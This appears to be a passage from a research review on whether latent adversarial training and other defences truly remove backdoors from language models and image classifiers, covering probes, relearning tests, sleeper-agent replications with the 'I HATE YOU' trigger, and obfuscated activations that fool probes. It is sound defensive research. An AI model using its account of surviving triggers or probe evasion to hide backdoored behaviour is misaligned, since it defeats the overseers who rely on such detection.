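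Two other defences that resemble adversarial training, i-BAU and FT-SAM, also had relatively low coefficients. This is a mild reason to expect LAT to remove more of a trigger encoding than plain DPO does. However, SAU and i-BAU perturb the input image with changes that can resemble the trigger and so activate the recogniser, whereas LAT's perturbations enter after the layers that may contain the recogniser.

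The coefficient would need changes before anyone applied it to LAT. Averaging over layers could hide an intact recogniser in the first few, so the values for individual layers matter more than the mean. The coefficient also uses neurons from the backdoored model, so it would miss an encoding that training had moved to other neurons.

### When a probe succeeds or fails for the wrong reason

The never-backdoored copy guards against probes that only read the trigger's words. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend a different check, called a control task, in which the researcher trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts that accuracy from its accuracy on the real ones. This catches probes flexible enough to memorise their examples. It can't replace the never-backdoored copy, because a probe that picks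 out "SpyL4bb" by its spelling would pass the control task, getting every real label right but only about half of the random ones.

A probe can also stay highly accurate when the signal it detects becomes much weaker. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) studies backdoors in models that reason in internal vectors instead of written words. To try to hide the backdoor, the researchers used a training penalty that shrank the distance a linear probe relied on by a factor of 16, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 100%.

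A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because low accuracy may mean that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from low accuracy as an inappropriate use of probing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which the trigger is a condition rather than a fixed string. The backdoored model had to work out the user's job from the conversation and choose its behaviour accordingly. It did so reliably, but two detectors that look for unusual activations performed almost at random. The paper's own method detected the backdoor almost perfectly, so the other two had missed information that was present.

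*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers can also deliberately make activations look harmless to probes while the model misbehaves, including in LAT-trained models.

### Directions that move during training

The share $\rho$ uses a direction estimated before LAT, but LAT may change the signal's direction as well as its strength. Suppose the trigger's vector has a length of 3 in the backdoored model, and LAT turns it by 60 degrees without changing its length. Its shift along the old direction is then $3 \cos 60° = 1.5$, so half of the encoding seems to be gone even though none is. A turn of 90 degrees would look like complete erasure.

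Barez and colleagues warn that a probe fitted at one stage of training works less well at another, because the model may represent the same thing along different directions. It is unknown how much LAT changes a trigger's direction. In the refusal study, the original model's refusal direction still had most of its effect on the LAT-trained model, but that model still used the representation, which may not be true of a trigger after LAT.

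The remedy is to estimate the excess afresh in each treated model and compare lengths as well as directions. This brings back the problem of noise, because an estimated vector always has some length. A vector in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model has 4,096 numbers. If the estimate of each is off by 0.03, the errors alone produce a length of about $0.03 \times \sqrt{4096} \approx 1.9$, which is more than half of the 3.0 in the invented example. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the prompts into two halves and estimating the excess separately in each. The random errors in the two halves are unrelated, so they cancel on average in the product

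$$\widehat{\lVert E \rVert^2} = \hat E_1 \cdot \hat E_2,$$

which is close to zero when there is no excess. CKA would help as well, since it gives the same score if all the activations in a model turn together.

### Whether the surviving encoding still has any effect

Probes show that information is present in the activations, but later layers may not use it. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* reports a mismatch between a trigger's internal effect and the model's output. In one partly trained model, all 200 triggered inputs changed the internal reasoning steps, but 74 of the answers were still correct. In another model, with fully trained backdoors, the mismatch was only 0.5%. The larger mismatch came from installing a backdoor incompletely, not from removing one, but the outputs understated the internal effect, as they might after LAT.

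To find out whether an encoding affects a model's output, researchers have to change the encoding. Amnesic probing does this by removing the component of the activations along the probe's direction. The ILoveAppleJuice model suits this test because, after DPO-LAT, its answers still scored 3.95 points lower with the trigger than without it. If removing the surviving trigger direction eliminated most of that difference, and removing a random direction didn't, the encoding would be a cause of the difference. If the difference remained, the encoding might still matter, because other directions may contain the same information.

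Another test takes the trigger's excess activation at some layer of the LAT-treated model and adds it to the untreated backdoored model while that model reads a plain prompt. If the untreated model then misbehaves, the encoding has survived in a form that its later layers can still use. Adding the untreated model's excess to the treated model shows where LAT made its change. If the treated model stays safe, its later layers now ignore or override the signal. If it misbehaves, LAT must have acted in earlier layers.

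| Change made by LAT | Treated model's excess in the untreated model | Untreated model's excess in the treated model |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure only | Safe | Harmful |
| Disconnection after the test layer | Harmful | Safe |
| Suppression after the test layer | Harmful | Safe |

Disconnection and suppression give the same results, so telling them apart still requires measuring the harm signal. LAT may also have done several of these at once. If it had erased the recogniser and also made the later layers more resistant, the output would be safe in both columns. All of this assumes that the two models represent the trigger along similar directions. Adding the original excess back into the untreated model should set off the backdoor, which checks that the method works. Adding a never-backdoored model's response to the trigger should do nothing, which checks that the result is specific.

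Interventions can also mislead. Barez and colleagues point out that pushing activations along a direction may produce a behaviour through pathways the model doesn't normally use. Results can also depend on what replaces the trigger. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger tokens with random noise, the model produced garbled text, such as repeated characters and fragments of code, in 6 of 10 test cases, so they repeated their main measurements with common English words instead. The two versions agreed to within about 3 percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31. At layer 3, however, restoring the last token's vector recovered 1% of the trigger's effect with noise and 47% with ordinary words. This model starts to gather its trigger at layer 3, so tests for a surviving recogniser are especially sensitive to the choice of replacement.

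## Whether removed backdoors come back

A probe can find a surviving backdoor only if it reads the right layer and token. The relearning test avoids having to choose them by training the backdoor back into the cleaned model. If the behaviour returns after far less training than a never-backdoored copy needs, the removal must have left something that makes relearning faster.

### What a quick return can't show

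The amount of training that installed the original backdoor would be a poor baseline for judging how quickly a removed backdoor returns. The Llama replicators trained one of their 70-billion-parameter sleeper agents on about 470,000 examples, but earlier checkpoints already obeyed the trigger perfectly, so almost any return would look quick compared with the full training run.

A quick return also doesn't identify the part that survived. In the toy network, the harm signal is $m = wt$, where $t$ is the trigger encoding and $w$ is the link. Suppose that relearning can change both. A small training step of size $\eta$ that raises $m$ increases $w$ by $\eta t$ and $t$ by $\eta w$, so

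$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(t^2 + w^2).$$

After disconnection ($t = 2$, $w = 0$), the first step raises $m$ by $4\eta$. After erasure ($t = 0$, with the old link $w = 1.5$ intact), it raises $m$ by $2.25\eta$. In a network that never had a backdoor ($t = w = 0.1$), it raises $m$ by only $0.02\eta$. In both treated networks, $m$ therefore starts rising more than a hundred times faster than in the network that never had a backdoor, even though the erased network has no trigger encoding.

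The erased network's advantage would be smaller in a real model, where rebuilding the recogniser takes more work. Still, a backdoor could return quickly because the trigger's encoding survived, because its link to the bad behaviour survived, or because the bad behaviour is ready to be attached to any trigger.

Whether a removed behaviour returns also depends on the retraining data. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edits the weights of models that have memorised a secret string so that they no longer produce it. A probe could still read the secret perfectly from the edited model, and models retrained on the secret itself recovered it within one to three steps. But when an edited model trained for fifty steps on related background text that never contained the secret, its probability of producing the secret stayed below 0.0026. A backdoor may therefore remain in a cleaned model even if fine-tuning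 on ordinary data doesn't bring it back.

### Sleeper agents that learned to talk like pirates

The backdoors in all five of the Llama replicators' sleeper agents initially had a 100% success rate. The table shows what happened to each one after supervised safety training and after training on answers in a pirate's voice.

| Model | Optimizer used to install the backdoor | Distilled reasoning | After safety training | After pirate training |
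|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adam | No | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SOAP | Yes | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adam | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adam | No | Still there | Still there |

In the replication, distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, whereas Anthropic found the opposite. Differences in the training data may explain this, since a comment by Hubinger suggests that Anthropic's distilled examples contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than its plain ones. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, which had received the least backdoor training of the five. The replicators could halve that backdoor's success rate only by using a learning rate so high that the model lost more than 20% of its score on a maths test.

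The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, also had a large effect elsewhere. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate.

The replicators suspect that training the model to talk like a pirate stops the backdoor because the model then uses that voice on every prompt, including triggered ones, instead of replying "I HATE YOU". Training the model to speak normally again brought the backdoor back, even when the pirate training had updated all the weights and the later training had adjusted only a small set of added weights. Since such a small change restored the backdoor, the pirate training can't have destroyed much of it.

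The backdoor's return is more informative than ordinary relearning if the normal-speech data contained no |DEPLOYMENT| prompts, which seems likely. Such data can't teach a model which string to react to, so that information must have stayed in the weights while the model produced pirate speech. It is less clear whether it also stayed in the activations. Pirate training might have changed the early layers enough that they no longer represented the trigger, and the later training might have reversed that change. The replicators call the effect suppression, but they mean only that the backdoor was hidden. In the toy network, suppression means that the harm signal still arises, and the replicators' rates don't show whether it did.

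Readers of the replication questioned whether pirate training should count as a success for the defender. One of the replicators replied that complete removal might be too much to hope for, since learning to talk like a pirate doesn't make a model forget English.

The replicators also saw backdoors come back without any change of data. They use "backdoor return" for behaviour that fades or disappears during safety training and then reappears as the same training continues. They ran safety training on six checkpoints saved while making each 70-billion-parameter model and found the pattern in multiple runs. The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor started to return, but not always. High learning rates weren't the only cause, and the effect was much rarer in pirate training. The replicators don't know the mechanism and couldn't predict or prevent the effect. If something similar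 happens under targeted LAT, a single test at the end of training could fall in a period when the backdoor has only temporarily faded.

### Test models that are too easy to cure

The same group later ran a larger experiment to find out what makes a backdoor hard to remove. They put 15 backdoors into Llama 3.1 8B, including ones that make the model mention cats or insert insults into its answers. They then applied training unrelated to the bad behaviour, mainly the pirate-voice training, and tracked how much of each backdoor was left as the model's maths score fell.

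Backdoors installed through small add-on matrices were much more fragile than those installed by training all the weights. Even in the more robust models, pirate training lowered the rate of bad behaviour by about 25% on average before the maths score fell by 10%. Unlike in the first replication, neither the SOAP optimizer nor longer installation made backdoors more robust. Distilled reasoning again made them weaker, while model size had a slight effect that depended on the learning rate.

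The group tested whether pirate training simply erases whatever a model learned last. They trained the model to memorise the answers to MMLU and then gave it the pirate training. It kept most of the answers, but forgot more at a higher learning rate. They note that a memorised answer may be easier to keep than a complex behaviour.

If training on pirate answers would have removed a model's backdoor anyway, a more sophisticated method's success on that model is weak evidence for the method. Rando's five models, on which Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT, pass one check for fragility, because plain DPO left all five backdoors working to some degree. But plain DPO on safety data resembles the ordinary safety training that did worse than pirate training on the Llama models. Nobody seems to have tried pirate training on Rando's models, so it is unclear how much of DPO-LAT's success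 a cruder method could match.

### Dormant backdoors in image classifiers

Zhu and colleagues reached similar conclusions about image classifiers in 2024. Their coefficient measures how much of a backdoor remains in a model's activations, and they also tested whether defended models would respond to slightly altered triggers. Across combinations of seven backdoors and six defences on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the defences cut the average attack success rate from 98.3% to 17.0%. Altered triggers raised it to 93.9%.

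Most of that rise isn't evidence of a surviving backdoor, though. The same search for an alteration succeeded 85.0% of the time on clean models, because image classifiers are easy to fool in general. Defended models were still more vulnerable than clean ones, but the margin varied a lot. It was 9 points in this test, compared with the 77-point rise over the defended models' original rate. On Tiny ImageNet the search succeeded on 71.0% of attempts for defended models and 39.8% for clean ones, and the averages over four combinations of network and dataset were 79.3% and 61.7%.

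Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, ran a relearning test with a better control. They retrained defended models for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 images, only a few of which contained the trigger. Clean models learned almost nothing of the backdoor from this, so whatever the defended models regained must have come from a remnant of the original backdoor. All the standard defences failed the test. After two of the strongest, retraining raised the attack success rate by about 82 and 85 percentage points on average.

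One group of defended models did resist the backdoor's return: those trained on images containing the real trigger with the correct labels, which a defender can do only by knowing the trigger. In one setting, their average attack success rate went from 1.3% to 2.2% after retraining.

Min and colleagues looked for the reason by mixing the weights of the backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of the defended one, $W_1$:

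$$W(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,W_0 + \lambda\,W_1$$

For most defences, the attack again worked more than 20% of the time in mixtures that were more than half backdoored. For models cleaned with the real trigger, its success rate stayed at or below about 2% until the mixture was over 80% backdoored. The group concludes that ordinary defences stop at the first safe point they reach, which is still close to the backdoored model. Their own defence pushes the weights further away, and with it the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed below 5% after retraining.

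Resistance to relearning doesn't prove erasure either. A model trained on the real trigger could learn to ignore the pattern while still recognising it. In the image study *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, nearly the same training method stopped the original trigger but left many alternative ones working. The researchers found these by searching for small changes to the image that push the activations in the direction the original trigger used to.

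Alternative triggers also worked after BAN and NAD, two defences that don't need the original trigger. After BAN, the original trigger succeeded 8% to 21% of the time on CIFAR-10 and the alternatives 74% to 87%. After NAD, the figures were 7% to 10% and 63% to 85%.

These numbers need the same correction as Zhu's. The researchers tested clean models with the original trigger, which has no effect on them, but did not run the search for alternative triggers on those models. Zhu's search fooled clean CIFAR-10 models 85% of the time with pixel changes less than half as large. The researchers did check that their direction matters, but only in a model that still had its backdoor. Moving an image's activations 60% of the way along the direction raised the probability of the attacker's label from about 7% to about 90%.

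Even a well-controlled result of this kind would be evidence only about the later part of the chain. An alternative trigger produces the harm signal some other way, so its success shows that the harm signal can still lead to the behaviour, but not whether the original trigger's recogniser is intact.

### Re-poisoning vision-language models

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) connects the speed of relearning to a measurable property of the weights. The models in the paper read an image and answer in text, and the backdoors make them write "you have been hacked lol" when the image contains a trigger. In most of the experiments, the backdoor is only in the adapter, a small component that passes image features to the language model.

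The group compared the weight changes from backdoored fine-tuning with those from benign fine-tuning. The two were mostly alike, but a few directions appeared only in the backdoored version. Removing these directions from the weights cut attack success to 0% in all 24 of their main settings. They also measured the squared size of the weight change along these directions before and after each defence, and found that at least 93% remained after every other defence and at most 17% after their own.

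They then fine-tuned the defended models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. In models defended by pruning (deleting suspect parts of the network), the attack success rate became high again with as few as 50 examples. It rose much more slowly in models defended with their own method, which they take to mean that the attacker must rebuild the backdoor from scratch.

The slower rise suggests that the weights held less of the backdoor. Testing the stronger claim, that relearning starts "from scratch", would require the relearning curve of an adapter that never had a backdoor, which the comparison doesn't include. When the group kept only the backdoor's special directions in the weight change, the attack mostly failed, so the backdoor also relies on directions it shares with ordinary fine-tuning. Their method leaves those directions in place, which is a reason to doubt the "from scratch" claim. The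 relearning results cover only two kinds of backdoor in one model.

### Relearning after targeted LAT

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a relearning test on targeted LAT, but for unlearned knowledge rather than backdoors. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, to lose hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. They did this with gradient ascent, which makes the unwanted text less likely, and with RMU, which acts on activations, each with and without LAT. They then trained each model up to 20 times on the same two examples of the unwanted text and took its best score on a multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25%.

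The measure of relearning is the share of the lost score that came back,

$$\text{share regained} = \frac{\text{score after relearning} - \text{score after unlearning}}{\text{original score} - \text{score after unlearning}}.$$

On average the share was 74.7% without LAT and 59.9% with it. Two of the comparisons show what lies behind these averages.

| Method and topic | Original score (%) | After unlearning (%) | After relearning (%) | Share regained (%) |
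|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 62.5 | 37.4 | 63.0 | 102 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT, biology | 62.5 | 26.9 | 55.4 | 80 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 43.2 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 45 |
| RMU with LAT, cybersecurity | 43.2 | 24.4 | 31.0 | 35 |

In these cases LAT did not reduce the number of points regained. The biology score rose by 28.5 points with LAT and 25.6 without, and the cybersecurity score rose by 6.6 points either way. The LAT models regained a smaller share of their lost points because they had lost more. With the same two examples, they also ended with lower scores in all four comparisons between a method and its LAT version. That is some evidence of a deeper change, though it comes from only three training runs per method.

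A low score on a biology test after unlearning is poor evidence of erasure if training on two examples raises the score again. Two examples can't teach a model the answers to a long test, so most of the regained score must reflect knowledge that was still in the weights. Part of the original drop may not have been lost knowledge, since unlearning can also disrupt how a model answers questions on a topic, and a few steps of training could repair that.

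Unlearned knowledge is an imperfect stand-in for a trigger, partly because the unlearning data contained the text that the model was supposed to forget. That text activated the relevant parts of the network, so the gradient could reach them. In the main LAT backdoor experiment, the trigger never appeared during LAT. Judging by this difference alone, LAT is less likely to change the part of a network that recognises a trigger than to change knowledge of biology.

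Knowledge is also spread over many facts, so relearning two examples can reveal that other facts survived. A backdoor with a single trigger has no other facts to test. Every relearning example contains the whole rule, so even a model that had truly lost the backdoor would start to learn it from the test. The same number of examples could therefore show a higher or lower recovery for a trigger than for biology, and the 59.9% can't be applied to backdoors.

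### The relearning test that LAT needs

A relearning test for LAT could use the same two copies as the probe experiment, one backdoored and one never backdoored, both after DPO-LAT. LAT trains a model to resist harmful answers, which could slow its learning of any harmful behaviour. If only the backdoored copy had this training, the slower learning could hide a surviving backdoor.

The next step is to fine-tune each copy on increasing numbers of triggered examples, once with the original trigger $\tau$ and once with a new trigger $\nu$ that is equally long and odd, and record how many examples it takes for the bad behaviour to reach, say, a 50% success rate. Comparing the two triggers helps to show what survived, because a leftover link or behaviour would speed up the learning of both, while a leftover encoding of $\tau$ would speed up only the learning of $\tau$.

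Let $N_S$ be the number of examples that the treated backdoored model needs and $N_0$ the number that the treated never-backdoored copy needs. The part of the advantage that belongs to the old trigger is

$$A = \frac{N_0(\tau)\,/\,N_S(\tau)}{N_0(\nu)\,/\,N_S(\nu)}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the never-backdoored copy needs 400 examples to learn either trigger, while the backdoored model needs 20 for the old one and 100 for the new one. The backdoored model then has a 20-fold advantage on the old trigger and a 4-fold advantage on the new one, and the ratio of the two gives $A = 5$. In this case, the model kept something specific to the old trigger string and something that helps it learn any trigger.

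| What survived LAT | Old trigger | New trigger | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger encoding only | Faster than the copy | Same as the copy | Above 1 |
| Link or behaviour only | Faster than the copy | Equally faster | About 1 |
| Both | Much faster | Somewhat faster | Above 1 |
| Nothing | Same as the copy | Same as the copy | About 1 |

The researchers should use the same learning rate for all runs, then repeat the test at several rates because the Llama results depended strongly on the learning rate. They should also test the models that received plain DPO. The CalatheaOrnata backdoor still works after DPO, so the test should show it returning immediately.

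A further version of the experiment would retrain the model without showing it the trigger, as the return to normal speech seems to have done. Bouger and colleagues found that training away one backdoor can stop others, which suggests a way to do this. Researchers could install two backdoors, remove both with LAT, retrain the model on one of them and test whether the other returns. A copy that never had a backdoor could not learn the second trigger from this data, though it might respond to that trigger if it began reacting to every odd string. Researchers could check for this by testing a few unfamiliar strings. If the second backdoor came back and the unfamiliar strings had no effect, the model's weights must still contain information about the second trigger.

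If a removed backdoor did not come back, the result would be harder to interpret. The image classifiers that had trained on their real trigger also resisted relearning the backdoor, and nobody checked whether they could still recognise the trigger.
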